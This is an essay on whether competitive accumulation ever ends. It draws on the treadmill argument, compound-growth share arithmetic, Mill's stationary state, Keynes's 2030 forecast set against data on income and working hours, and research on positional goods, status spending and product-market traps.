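# Does Competition Ever End, So That Accumulated Resources Are Spent on What Their Owners Value?

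## The claim, the objection to it, and the terms both use

People, firms and states often put off enjoying what they own so that they will own more later. A family saves part of its wages, and a company puts its profits into new machines instead of paying them out. Economists, evolutionary theorists and writers on the far future have asked where this leads when many agents do it at once while watching one another. An agent is anything that holds resources and decides how to use them, such as a person, a firm, a state or, in more speculative cases, a civilisation spanning many stars. The dispute is over whether agents can ever stop gathering resources and spend them on what they wanted them for.

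Some writers think competition ends because growth must stop when land, energy or reachable galaxies run out. An agent that foresees this does not have to choose between its values and its competitive position. It can expand as fast as its most single-minded rival, then spend its resources on what it values once there is nothing more to gain by expanding. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the general principle in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, using Paul Christiano's name for it, the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that agents with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals and need to differ from them only in how they use what they gain.

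The objection is the treadmill argument. Whoever consumes loses share to rivals who invest, so competition never leaves room to consume while even one rival is still investing. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023) applies this to space, where agents who want resources for anything besides copying themselves might gradually lose out to agents who do nothing else. Assadi gives the spread of farming in the Stone Age as a precedent. Early farmers ate worse and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but a given area of land fed more of them, and the larger populations tended to win fights over territory. Farming spread over nearly the whole world, although most people would probably not have chosen it.

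*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, puts the argument in economic terms. If machines can do all the work, almost all income comes from owning capital. Without strong redistribution, nearly everything then ends up with the people who started out richest, save the most and invest for long-run growth. Today a spendthrift's heirs can rebuild the family fortune from their wages, but in an automated economy the family would essentially never recover its place. Trammell and Patel advise anyone who has reached the top and wants to stay there to save almost everything, and they give no date when the saving can stop.

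### Terms from a valley of farms

Both sides distinguish three uses of resources, which a valley of farms can illustrate. *Consumption* means using resources on what their owner values for its own sake, and not to gain or protect more resources. A farmer who gives a sack of grain to the harvest feast consumes it. *Productive investment* is spending that enlarges the total stock of resources. If the farmer sows the sack instead, the valley will have more grain next autumn than it otherwise would. *Contest spending* only moves resources from one holder to another or prevents such a move, as when the farmer sells the sack to pay a lawyer in a boundary dispute. His neighbour's spending on a lawyer also counts, as does spending on door locks, border guards, and advertising that merely moves customers from one brand of soap to another.

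Whether spending is consumption or contest spending depends on its purpose and effect, not on what the money buys. An expensive watch is consumption for a man who loves watches and contest spending for a salesman who wears it to win clients from a rival. A lot of spending is both, as when a farmer enjoys a dinner that also keeps him fit to plough. There is no sharp boundary between the two kinds, but some cases are clear. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, lists humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship and philosophy among the things people enjoy for their own sake, and worries that none of them need survive in a population that competition has shaped for output alone.

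A farmer's *share* is the fraction of all the valley's resources that he holds. It can fall even while his resources grow, if other farmers' resources grow faster.

His *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which he counts later value for less than present value. At a rate of 5%, he is indifferent between 100 sacks now and 105 next year. Small differences in this rate have large effects over long periods. At 1%, 100 sacks a century from now are worth about 37 sacks today to him, and at 5% they are worth less than one. A *patient* agent is one with a low discount rate. As long as investment returns more than that rate, such an agent does better by its own reckoning if it waits to spend, at least if it values the hundredth feast as much as the first.

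Finally, a *closed frontier* is one where every reachable resource has an owner. In the valley, this happens once every field belongs to somebody, and a farmer who wants more land then has to get it from another farmer. The frontier beyond the Earth is still open. *How to make the future better* suggests that the solar system's unclaimed resources could provide something like a billion times the energy of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A country or company with a temporary technical lead could use that lead to claim these resources and permanently outgrow everyone else, without military action.

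### What consumption costs in share

The treadmill argument rests on a piece of compound-interest arithmetic. Let each agent earn a yearly return *r* on its wealth, reinvest a fraction *s* of that return, and consume the rest. Its wealth then grows at the rate *s* times *r*. For two agents A and B, dividing one's wealth by the other's gives

A(t) / B(t) = A(0) / B(0) × exp((s_A − s_B) r t)

where t is the number of years and exp is the exponential function. Only the difference between the two reinvested fractions matters, multiplied by the return. If A and B both consume a fifth of their returns, the ratio between them never moves, and they could go on like that for ever. Consumption costs share only against somebody who consumes less.

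Suppose A and B each start with one unit of wealth and earn a 5% annual return. A reinvests all of the return and B reinvests 80% of it, so A's growth rate is one percentage point higher than B's.

| Year | A's wealth | B's wealth | B's share | B's consumption that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 148 | 55 | 27% | 0.55 |
| 250 | 268,000 | 22,000 | 7.6% | 220 |
| 500 | 72 billion | 485 million | 0.7% | 4.9 million |

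The fourth column illustrates the treadmill argument, since B's share falls almost to zero, but the fifth raises a difficulty for it, because B consumes more every year. The equation describes only B's position relative to A and doesn't prevent B from consuming. To conclude that B has "no room to consume", one has to add either that a small share is dangerous, because A may use its greater resources to take what B has, or that the share itself is what matters.

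Bostrom distinguishes two ways of losing. An agent may lose its holdings to rivals and die out, as usually happens in nature. Or it may keep all its holdings and survive indefinitely, but make up an ever smaller share of the whole. He doubts that an agent with a shrinking share could stop its rivals from seizing its property in the long run. Even if it could, he would call the second outcome a disaster, because the fast growers would have taken space, sunlight and matter that others would have put to better use. That judgement is about the opportunity the world loses, so it gives B no reason to feel poor.

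Some economists build the relative standard into their definitions. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), a theoretical study of investors who learn in different ways, counts an agent as surviving only if its share stays above some fixed positive level in the long run. B fails that test even though it has 485 million times its original fortune. Trammell and Patel address their advice to people concerned with their place in the distribution rather than their absolute budget, so a reader who cares only about the budget can ignore much of it.

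A legal rule can matter little by one of the two standards and a great deal by the other. American foundations must generally spend at least 5% of their assets each year. At a 5% return, this leaves nothing to reinvest, so the foundation does not grow. Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher under full automation, and conclude that the rule would then hardly matter. That is right for the foundation's absolute size, which would still grow by 45% a year at a 50% return. But at either return, the foundation falls behind a rival that spends nothing by five percentage points a year, and over a century its share of their combined wealth drops from half to under 1%.

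The appeal of waiting follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose A and B both stop reinvesting at year 100 and live on their returns. A can then consume 7.4 units a year forever, and B only 2.7. B consumed about 13 units over the century while A consumed nothing, but A makes up the difference in less than three years. An agent that does not discount the future would much prefer to be A, provided the stopping point arrives. If it never arrives, A has 72 billion units of wealth by year 500 and has consumed none of it.

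### Growth can stop while shares still move

In the valley, the stopping point might come when farmers have planted every field and dug every useful ditch, so that an extra sack of seed adds nothing to the harvest. The growth that reinvesting produces, *r* in the equation, is then zero. That makes the exponent zero whatever A and B do with their grain, so the ratio between their farms stays fixed. The harvest still comes in each autumn, and B can eat all of its portion without losing any land to A.

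Resources that can be stored, such as fuel, complicate this a little. An agent that burns its fuel for pleasure ends up with a smaller share of what remains than one that saves it. But the saver's supply does not grow, and the spender loses nothing to the saver if its remaining fuel is safe.

The argument depends mostly on that "if". Suppose the fields have stopped improving, but A hires men to move the boundary stones and takes 1% of B's remaining land each year. Starting from half the valley, B is down to about 18% after a century, a faster decline than reinvestment caused in the earlier example. To prevent this, B must pay guards with grain it had meant for feasts. A may then hire more men. The surplus still goes to the contest, even though no one in the valley is growing richer.

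Shares can change even without theft. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* models investors who put their wealth into assets that pay out only in some states of the world. The economy's total wealth can vary in any way within fixed bounds, which rules out lasting growth but doesn't affect who gains on whom. If only one investor bets according to the true probabilities, that investor's share tends towards the whole. The end of growth is therefore not enough to freeze shares. The agents must also stop exposing their holdings to one another, whether through force or through wagers.

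Whether growth ends is thus a separate question from whether the contest for shares ends. The first might have a clear physical answer while the second stays open. Much of the disagreement between the optimists and their critics comes from answering one question and treating the other as settled.

Assadi and the philosopher William MacAskill both consider a time when technical progress has largely ended, but they predict different outcomes. Assadi thinks this could sharpen competition. A growing population might consume any surplus once income can no longer rise. Selection would also have time to eliminate every practice that is not advantageous, because the advantageous practices would no longer keep changing as they do now. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill expects stability, because new inventions have so often overturned the powerful and there would be no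 more of them. The two predictions are partly compatible, since the powerful may keep their position but have to compete hard to do so. Whether they can ever stop competing depends on how easily others can take what they hold, and the end of invention does not determine that.

There are three possible ways off the treadmill. The first is a physical limit, which ends growth but, as the boundary stones show, need not end the contest. The second is secure holdings, which could come from a binding agreement among rivals or from a *defence-dominant* situation, in which holding resources takes much less effort than seizing them. Forethought's essay suggests that if star systems turn out to be defence-dominant, their first allocation could last indefinitely, though it notes that such periods were temporary in the past. Castles and trenches each protected defenders only until attackers found a way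 to overcome them. The third is a single power with no rivals, which Bostrom calls a singleton. Assadi lists three things that could stop competitive pressure: world government, strong coordination among several powers, and a strong advantage for defenders. He leaves out physical limits, which makes sense because he is concerned with the contest.

Secure property may not be enough to ensure that resources are spent on valued ends. Bostrom points out that values can drift over many generations, so the heirs of people who saved for the sake of art or friendship may no longer want either. He also describes a free-rider problem in which a million people may all wish for lives rich in such things to exist in the distant future, but each sees that a private contribution would make a negligible difference and spends the money elsewhere. Some agents may never have had a goal beyond growth, like those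 with the "locust-like" value systems in Carlsmith's talk, who just want to expand and use up resources as fast as possible.

Three questions apply to any case, whether a historical economy or a hypothetical civilisation: did growth stop, could spending still shift shares of resources afterwards, and what was left to consume? The third matters even if growth stopped and spending could no longer shift shares, because competition can use up much of what the competitors were trying to win, and the winners may have forgotten what they wanted it for.

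## Mill's and Keynes's forecasts of an end to accumulation

Economists predicted an end to the accumulation of wealth long before anyone applied the idea to other stars. The two best-known forecasts are by John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes. Mill argued in 1848 that people would stop adding to their capital because saving would no longer pay. Keynes argued in 1930 that people would lose interest in accumulating more because they would have enough. His forecast is easier to check because he gave it a date, 2030.

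### Why Mill expected saving to stop paying

In *The Principles of Political Economy*, Mill argues that at any time and place there is some rate of profit below which people in general will not save merely to grow richer. This minimum depends on what economists now call their discount rate, and on how much they fear losing what they invest. Mill thought 3 or 4% was as good an inducement to save in the England of his day as 30 or 40% had been under King John. Once profits fall to the minimum, capital stops growing and the country reaches the *stationary state*.

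Profits fall because capital grows faster than the opportunities to use it. If savings pile up while the population stays the same, employers compete for the same workers and wages rise. Without new inventions, those workers produce no more than before, so the extra wages come out of profits. If the population grows too, farmers have to use worse land to feed the additional people, food becomes more expensive, and employers must raise wages to cover it, which also lowers profits. Mill believed that profits in England were always close to the minimum and would reach it within a few years if nothing intervened.

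Mill named four things that held profits up. Financial crises destroyed capital from time to time, inventions created new uses for it, and imports kept food cheap. Investors also sent money abroad, where it earned more, which removed surplus savings from England and paid for farms that shipped cheap food back. Imports and foreign investment both relied on land elsewhere that farmers were not yet using intensively, so neither could hold profits up for ever once the frontier closed, though invention has no such obvious limit.

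Earlier economists had dreaded the stationary state. Adam Smith assumed that ordinary people would live poorly in it, but Mill thought workers could protect their standard of living as well in a stationary economy as in a growing one if they had fewer children. He disliked the "trampling, crushing, elbowing" of commercial life and thought the best condition was one in which nobody is poor, nobody wants to be richer, and nobody fears being pushed back by others trying to get ahead. Inventions would continue, but they would shorten the working day instead of enlarging fortunes. He hoped people would choose to stop growth before they had to, while some solitude and wild land remained.

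Shares of wealth could still shift in Mill's stationary state, because profits there are low but not zero. Total capital stops growing because people on average spend all their profits, but some still save. If the profit rate is 1%, and one family reinvests all its profits while an equally rich family spends all of its own, the first family will hold about 73% of their joint wealth after a century. Mill wrote that unusually keen savers merely take the place of others who spend their fortunes, so the total stays level while its ownership changes. He also proposed to limit what anyone could inherit to enough for a modest independent living. His aim was a more equal distribution, but the limit would also stop a family from compounding its wealth over several generations.

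### Keynes's century of compound growth

Keynes first gave *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* as a talk to student and economics societies in 1928 and published it in October 1930, in the middle of a slump. Keynes (1930) dismissed the pessimism of the time as short-sighted and asked how people would live a hundred years later.

Keynes illustrated the power of compound interest with the treasure that Francis Drake stole from Spain in 1580. Queen Elizabeth invested about £40,000 of it in foreign trade. By 1930 Britain's foreign investments were worth about £4 billion and earned about 6.5% a year. The British spent half of those earnings and reinvested the other half. At the remaining 3.25%, Keynes wrote, £40,000 would have grown to roughly the actual total. (An exact calculation over 350 years gives £2.9 billion.) Like investor B in the earlier table, Britain in Keynes's account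 consumed part of its returns and still grew far richer. Had it reinvested everything at 6.5%, the £40,000 would have grown to about £150 trillion, some 37,000 times what Britain held abroad. No economy could have paid 6.5% on such a sum, and the fall in profits that Mill predicted would have set in long before.

Keynes predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would rise four- to eightfold over the century to 2030, which requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1% a year. He supposed that capital might grow by 2% a year, which would multiply it about sevenfold over the century, and that technical efficiency was improving by more than 1% a year. He also assumed no important wars and no important increase in population.

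Whether people would then stop striving depended on what they wanted. Keynes divided human needs into *absolute* ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and *relative* ones, which they feel only if satisfying those needs makes them superior to others. He conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living. But he thought that people would satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon and turn their energies to other things. He expected that most would still want a little work to feel content, and that the remaining work could be shared out through a fifteen-hour week.

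Keynes expected some people to keep pursuing wealth even after there was plenty for everyone. Others would stop admiring them and would see the love of money for its own sake as a kind of illness. He did not consider what such people might do with their growing share of the world's capital. He wrote that avarice would have to remain respectable for the next century, because only accumulation could create plenty.

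### Income, hours and saving since 1930

Keynes was right about income. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, puts British output per person in 2011 at 5.15 times its level in 1931. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, found the United States on course for an eightfold rise between 1929 and 2029. Multpl's *US Real GDP Per Capita* puts American output per person in September 2026 at about $71,800 in 2012 prices, ten times its low point in December 1933. That comparison overstates long-run growth because it starts in the Depression. Total American output was 36% higher in 1929 than in 1933, according to FRED's *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* (2026), so the rise per person since 1929 is between seven- and eightfold. This growth came despite a world war and a large increase in population.

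Working hours fell much less than Keynes expected. His fifteen-hour week comes to 780 hours a year. The table gives average yearly hours per worker, including part-timers. The figures are OECD data compiled by JILPT, a Japanese labour research institute, in *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026). Countries count hours differently, so JILPT warns against comparing their levels in a given year, but the trend within each country is meaningful.

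| Country | Hours in 1985 | Hours in 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2,093 | 1,617 | −23% |
| Germany | 1,666 | 1,331 | −20% |
| France | 1,654 | 1,491 | −10% |
| United Kingdom | 1,613 | 1,512 | −6% |
| United States | 1,882 | 1,796 | −5% |
| Sweden | 1,401 | 1,431 | +2% |

Working hours in Germany have fallen a long way towards Keynes's figure. FRED's *Average Annual Hours Worked by Persons Engaged for Germany* (2026) starts at 2,427 hours in 1950, so hours have fallen by about 45% since then, allowing for some mismatch between the two series.

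For earlier years, Huberman and Minns (2007), in *The times they are not changin’*, collected the weekly hours of full-time production workers outside farming in 14 countries. The average fell from 64 in 1870 to 57 in 1913 and 48 by 1929, so Keynes was writing just after an unusually steep drop. Even so, extending the long-run trend would not have given fifteen hours. Friedman puts the full-time American week at 69 hours in 1830 and 47 in 1930. Another century of decline at the same percentage rate would give 32 hours, and another fall of 22 hours would give 25.

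Keynes's forecasts of higher income and shorter hours were also much harder to meet together than separately. British men worked about 2,500 hours in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011, according to Crafts. If everyone in 2011 had cut their hours by the same proportion as a man going from 1,840 hours a year to 780, or fifteen a week, and output per hour had not changed, British output per person would have been only 2.2 times its 1931 level. A fourfold rise in income combined with a fifteen-hour week would have required output per hour to grow nearly thirteenfold. In the United States it rose about sixfold between 1930 and 2007, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025). People produced enough to have most of the income Keynes forecast or most of the leisure, but not both.

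Hours per worker also leave out changes in who works. Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, averaged over all adults aged 20 to 59, including those without jobs, and found that Americans work about 30 hours a week, not counting housework, about the same as in 1900. Men now work less, but more women have paid jobs. Hours have clearly fallen over a longer period and a wider range of ages. Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues (2025), in *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work*, estimate that people aged 15 to 64 worldwide worked 2,100 hours a year in 1800 and work 1,300 now. Output per hour meanwhile rose about 24-fold, but output per person only 15-fold. In that sense people took 35 to 40% of the gain as free time. Part of the difference from Gethin and Saez's result comes from teenagers, who now go to school instead of work.

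Keynes's forecast looks most accurate when hours are counted over a whole lifetime. Crafts calculated what a British man of 20 could expect if the death and retirement rates of his time stayed the same. In 1931 he could expect less than five years of retirement, and in 2011 more than 16. His expected waking hours outside paid work rose by 58%. Crafts reckons that a lifetime version of Keynes's forecast, using the life expectancy that experts of the 1930s assumed, would have implied a 53% rise. But much of the actual increase comes from living longer. Expected hours of paid work fell by only a quarter, whereas the fifteen-hour week implied a fall of two-thirds. Men also do more housework than they did, so their leisure excluding housework rose by about 42%, a figure that depends on an educated guess about housework in 1931. In Switzerland, Avenir Suisse's *The Figure* estimates that a 20-year-old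 student today will average about 20 hours of work a week over a lifetime, compared with more than 40 for someone born in 1930.

Accumulation shows no sign of having slowed. British consumption per person rose 4.7-fold between 1931 and 2011, slightly less than output, so the British did not consume a larger share of what they produced as they grew richer. This is only indirect evidence on saving, because output that households do not consume goes to public services and net exports as well as to investment. Friedman gives a more direct figure for the United States, where the share of output needed just to replace worn-out and obsolete capital rose from just under 10% in 1929 to just under 16% in 2013, because businesses now rely more on equipment that doesn't last long.

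### Why people kept working

Pecchi and Piga (2008), in *Revisiting Keynes*, gathered replies from economists, including four Nobel laureates. Crafts draws several explanations from the collection, including new goods that created new wants, a desire to keep up with or outdo other people, and pay that made long hours worth working. Higher pay lets a worker earn the same amount in less time, but it also means giving up more income for each hour off. Keynes implicitly assumed that people would mostly respond by working less.

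New goods are hard to test as an explanation because they can also make leisure more attractive. Crafts cites the economic historian Dora Costa's finding that cheaper and more varied recreation made retirement more enjoyable. Luzzati, Proctor and D'Alessandro (2026), in *Stop Premature Obsolescence*, suggest that products now wear out or go out of date so quickly that replacing them has absorbed much of the gain from technology. Their model shows how longer-lasting products could reduce working time, but it does not establish how much of the past shortfall rapid replacement explains.

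Friedman used timing to compare some of the other explanations. The American working week fell until about 1970 and then stayed at 38 or 39 hours. More enjoyable work cannot easily explain this, because much of the shift from fields and factories to offices took place while hours were still falling. Almost half of American workers were on farms in 1870, and about 1% are now, while professionals and managers have gone from under 5% of workers to more than a third. Median family income fits the timing better. It grew by 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 and by 0.3% a year over the next four decades, as the gains went increasingly to people at the top. Friedman concludes that hours stopped falling mainly because most families stopped getting much richer.

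But inequality widened in nearly all rich countries, by Friedman's own account, and hours in Germany and Japan still kept falling. If unequal gains fully explained why hours stayed long, the people who gained should have cut back, but British time diaries show the reverse. Between 1974 and 2014, highly educated men's paid work rose from 320 to 332 minutes a day, averaged over the week, while that of men with little education fell from 356 to 318. High rewards for long hours, interesting jobs or rivalry for status would each explain this, but the diaries do not distinguish between them.

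The evidence I find hardest to square with a purely individual choice comes from comparing countries and periods.

Gethin and Saez find that paid leave, limits on working time and the spread of formal employment explain the shorter hours in the richest countries better than taxes do. Huberman and Minns find that before 1913, hours fell faster in European countries where more men could vote. Andreescu and colleagues date most of the worldwide decline in working hours to between 1860 and 1980, when trade unions and workers' parties were growing. These are correlations, and countries where people want more leisure may be more likely to legislate for it.

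They do fit the idea in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that long hours are partly a coordination failure, which is the treadmill argument on a small scale. A law that binds every worker and firm lets them all cut their hours without losing ground to one another.

Crafts adds a simpler reason, which is that people who expect a long retirement work more in middle age to save for it. The number of Britons drawing an occupational pension rose from 0.2 million in 1936 to 9.2 million in 2011. Mill had already distinguished such saving from accumulation proper, because people who save for old age mean to spend the money later. To that extent, people work long weeks to pay for consumption in retirement, and their savings are eventually spent.

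### Plenty without a stationary state

Keynes predicted that people would stop accumulating once they had plenty, but people in Britain and the United States have not stopped, even though incomes are at least five times higher than in 1930. The record since then also counts against the claim that competition leaves no room to consume, since British consumption per person more than quadrupled while investment and rivalry continued.

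Mill's forecast remains untested. Inventions kept opening new uses for capital, so saving continued to earn a return, and people could still improve their position relative to their neighbours by saving more. Testing the forecast would require an economy in which invention had ended or some physical limit had stopped growth. People might then settle into the leisure Mill hoped for, or they might put as much effort into taking wealth from one another as they had put into accumulating it.

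Mill thought growth mattered little for its own sake in the richest countries, but that a country must not fall far behind its neighbours if it was to stay independent. By Friedman's figures, American military spending rose from just under 1% of output in 1929 to somewhat under 5% in 2013. A stationary country with armed neighbours would still have to pay for its defence and could no longer count on growth to cover the cost.

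## Competition for rank after basic needs are met

Keynes admitted that people might never satisfy their wish to outdo one another, but he based his forecast on their other needs. If the wish to outdo others is strong enough, competition could outlast every material shortage, even with no armed neighbour to drive it. People would compete for *positional goods*, whose worth to their owner depends on what others have. The tallest house in a village is worth less to its owner once somebody builds a taller one, whereas a warm coat keeps its owner just as warm if the neighbours buy warmer ones.

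The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), where he contrasted a material economy, whose output can keep growing as productivity rises, with a positional economy. His definition of the positional economy, quoted on the memorial page *Note Biografiche*, covers goods, services, jobs and social relationships that are either scarce "in some absolute or socially imposed sense", such as a house with a harbour view, or prone to crowding as more people use them, such as an open road. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, the core chapters of the book, Hirsch argues that no amount of growth can satisfy the desire for distinction, exclusive access or positions of leadership. As people spend more of their income on such things, extra output does less to give them what they want. Shaharit's essay on the book, *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better*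 (2016), takes its title from Hirsch's image of a crowd in which each person stretches for a better view.

Some of this rivalry wastes very little. When two families bid for the only house with a harbour view, the winner's extra money goes to the seller, who can spend it on anything. Rivals waste more when they compete by using up labour and materials, as when applicants take further degrees to stand out for a fixed number of jobs. Some of the spending on degrees is still productive. Hirsch's son Donald points out in *Note Biografiche* that a better educated workforce produces more, although employers also filter by qualifications beyond the point where these help much to show who can do the job.

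### A spending race between two households

Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, explains why such rivalry can leave everyone worse off. He asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 square feet and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most people, he reports, choose the smaller house. When the choice is between four weeks of holiday where others get six and two weeks where others get one, most choose the four weeks. Frank concludes that people care more about rank in housing than in free time, so they work too much and spend too much on housing.

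A game with two neighbouring households shows how this happens. Each chooses a modest house or a large one. The large house requires extra working hours, which the household counts as a loss of 3 points a year, while the extra rooms themselves are worth only 1 point. A household also gains 4 points if its house is the larger of the two and loses 4 if it is the smaller. The table gives one household's yearly score relative to its score when both houses are modest.

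| | Neighbour has a modest house | Neighbour has a large house |
|---|---|---|
| Household has a modest house | 0 | −4 |
| Household has a large house | +2 | −2 |

A household scores 2 points more with the large house, whatever its neighbour does. So both build large houses and score −2, although both would have scored 0 with modest ones. Neither has gained rank, and each has given up 3 points of free time for 1 point of space.

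The result depends on the households caring more about rank in one good than in the other. If they cared about rank in free time just as much, so that having less of it than the neighbour also lost a household 4 points and having more gained it 4, building alone would score −2 instead of +2, and neither would build. Frank similarly argues that two countries that minded falling behind in comfort as much as in weapons would have no arms race.

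A yearly tax of 3 points on large houses would end the race, because building one would then lower a household's score by 1 point whatever the neighbour did. Both households would keep modest houses and pay no tax. With a tax of 1 point, both would still build large houses, but the money could pay for something useful.

An agreement to stay modest would also leave both households at 0, but either could gain 2 points by breaking it. If the neighbour can respond by building a year later, the household that breaks the agreement gains 2 points for one year and loses 2 points every year afterwards. Any household with a discount rate below 100% would then keep the agreement. This is easier for two neighbours than for a city, because a city's residents cannot all watch one another, and one family's restraint hardly affects what the rest do.

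Frank's preferred remedy in *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (2008) is a progressive consumption tax, which taxes households at a higher rate the more they spend. Because saving is untaxed, people would invest some of the money they stopped spending on display. The tax could reduce competition for rank and also make wealth accumulate faster.

The two households in the game are equals, which makes the tax look better than it might be in practice. Hopkins's *Cardinal Sins?* models people with different incomes who care how far ahead of or behind others they are. They mostly consume more than they would if they didn't care about status, but the allocation that maximises total welfare can leave the rich worse off than they were when competing for status. The rich might therefore reject a reform that raises total welfare.

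### What people choose in surveys and what they do

Solnick and Hemenway (1998) put choices like Frank's to 257 staff and students at Harvard's School of Public Health. In one question, respondents chose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the lower income. Answers varied greatly from one good to another. *Mea Culpa*, the economist Robin Hanson's digest of such surveys, lists attractiveness and intelligence among the most positional goods in the 1998 results and holiday time as the least positional. In Solnick and Hemenway's 2005 survey, health and safety were among the least positional.

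Nobody in these surveys had to give up $50,000, so their answers may not predict what they would do. Hypothetical worlds are also hard to imagine, and someone picturing a world of much richer people may expect them to bid up house prices, whatever the question says about prices. Field experiments largely avoid these problems. *Status Goods* (Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which an Indonesian bank offered some customers a platinum credit card and others a plain-looking card with identical benefits. More customers wanted the platinum card, and its holders were more likely to use it around other people.

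The Dutch postcode lottery provides a test with much larger sums. Each week it draws a postcode, which contains 19 households on average, and pays €12,500 per ticket to the participants who live there. One of them also wins a BMW. Neighbours without tickets get nothing, while about €218,000 arrives in their street by chance. Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues surveyed 2,011 households in winning and nearby losing postcodes six months after the draws (*The Own and Social Effects of an Unexpected Income Shock*, 2008).

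A win next door raised a household's chance of buying a car by just under 5 percentage points, or close to 7 in a later version of the study quoted by Blattman. It also made the household's main car about half a year newer, a larger effect than winning €10,000 oneself. Households without tickets in winning postcodes were, if anything, less likely to own a BMW, which is evidence against a suggestion by a reader of Blattman's blog that neighbours were buying the winners' unwanted BMWs. Kuhn and colleagues also found weaker signs that people renovated the outsides of their homes, but no consistent effect on the neighbours' food, holidays, other durable goods or total monthly spending.

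With so many kinds of spending to test, a few results will look significant by chance. The car result is less likely to be due to chance, because it appears under several measures of a neighbour's winnings and is strongest among the nearest neighbours. Among households living next to a ticket-holder, the differences between winning and losing postcodes were in the same direction, but the sample was small. The main results also appear in the published version, *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors* (2011).

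The neighbours of people who received a windfall did not report being less happy. The estimates rule out a fall larger than about a sixth of the usual variation in a person's happiness from one year to the next. Frank cited evidence that people with richer neighbours are less happy. Both findings may be right, since a windfall is temporary and a neighbour's high salary usually is not.

Agarwal, Mikhed and Scholnick (2016) found a more serious harm in *Does Inequality Cause Financial Distress?*, a study of Canadian lottery prizes of random size in neighbourhoods of about 13 households. For every extra C$1,000 in the prize, bankruptcies among the winner's close neighbours rose by 2.4%. Among neighbours who went bankrupt, those near winners of larger prizes owned more valuable houses, cars and motorcycles, but had no more in cash or pensions. This is consistent with spending to keep up appearances.

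### Spending by people who live near the rich

Frank thinks such effects can spread through a whole society. When the highest earners build larger houses, they change what the people just below them regard as an acceptable house. Those people then build larger houses too, which changes the standard for the group below them. He calls this an expenditure cascade. The median new American house grew by about a third, from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, while the median earner's income grew by only about 15%. This comparison does not establish that a cascade was the cause, because families may also have found it easier to borrow.

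Bertrand and Morse (2012), in *Trickle-Down Consumption*, used American household spending surveys from 1980 to 2008 to test whether the poorer four-fifths of households spend more when the rich in their state do. They compared these households across states and years. A local boom could make both rich and poor spend more, so the researchers predicted the spending of each state's rich from that of similarly rich households elsewhere. When the rich spent 10% more, the poorer four-fifths spent about 2.5% more out of the same income. If top incomes had grown only as fast as the median, these households would have saved about 1.5 percentage points more of their income by the end of the 2000s.

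Rivalry may explain only part of how people's spending responds to the rich. In Bertrand and Morse's 2012 draft, this response depended little on how visible a good was. They suspected that places with more rich residents get more salons, health clubs and similar services, which everyone then uses. Their later version, *Trickledown Consumption*, found stronger responses for more visible goods and kept both rivalry and local supply as explanations.

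In a laboratory experiment, Freer, Friedman and colleagues (2026, *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab*) had participants earn money through a task and then decide how much of it to spend on digital decals. The decals had no use except that other group members could see them. In later rounds, participants could revise their purchases after seeing what the others had bought. Their spending rose about one for one with the group's average, and they spent more when the others could tell who had bought what.

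The participants rarely tried to finish just ahead of somebody, as they would have if they had wanted a particular rank. In the best-fitting model, people compare themselves with each peer and dislike being behind by a given amount more than they enjoy being ahead by the same amount. In any unequal pair, the person behind therefore loses more satisfaction than the person ahead gains. A group's total satisfaction from these comparisons is zero when everyone spends the same and negative otherwise, however rich its members become. Neighbours who all spend the same modest amount therefore get as much satisfaction from these comparisons as neighbours who all spend the same lavish amount.

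People may also keep buying things that they wish did not exist. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "product market trap" for a product that many people feel pressed to use because others do, though they would prefer a world without it. Their experiment, published as *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), offered real incentives to more than 1,000 American college students. By the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, TikTok and Instagram made the students better off. Once the researchers counted the harm to people who stay off a platform that others use, both platforms made the students worse off. That harm may come more from missing out on company than from losing rank.

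Luxury brands are closer to Hirsch's subject. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research reports that 44% of people who had bought themselves a brand such as Gucci or Rolex would prefer a world without any of those brands, as would 69% of people who owned none. These are again stated preferences, and most buyers were content for the brands to exist.

### How many rankings there are

Critics dispute Frank's distinction between positional and nonpositional goods. A Cato Institute article objects that he treats houses as positional, though builders can always make more of them, and leisure as nonpositional, though courtside basketball seats are strictly limited. The objection mixes Hirsch's test of whether supply is limited with Frank's test of whether people judge a good by comparison, but it does show that a broad category such as leisure contains both kinds of good. In a 2006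 critique, Kashdan and Klein doubt that leisure and government activity are much less positional than what Frank wants to tax, and they think he underrates people's ability to solve the problem voluntarily. In the two-household game, there is no case for a tax if free time is as positional as housing. The surveys support Frank on holidays, but they don't show how people would use the additional time.

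People can also choose where to compete. Frank himself describes a market for rank within firms. The most productive workers accept less than their output is worth in exchange for being near the top, and the least productive are paid more than their output is worth to make up for being near the bottom. Someone who cares little about rank can therefore earn more by joining a firm where they would be near the bottom.

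Having many rankings also helps. If people form groups of ten, only a tenth can come first. If everyone belongs to ten such groups and the rankings are unrelated, about 65% will come first in at least one. But the rankings of income, looks and education are related, and coming first in a chess club does little to console someone who cares about the size of his house.

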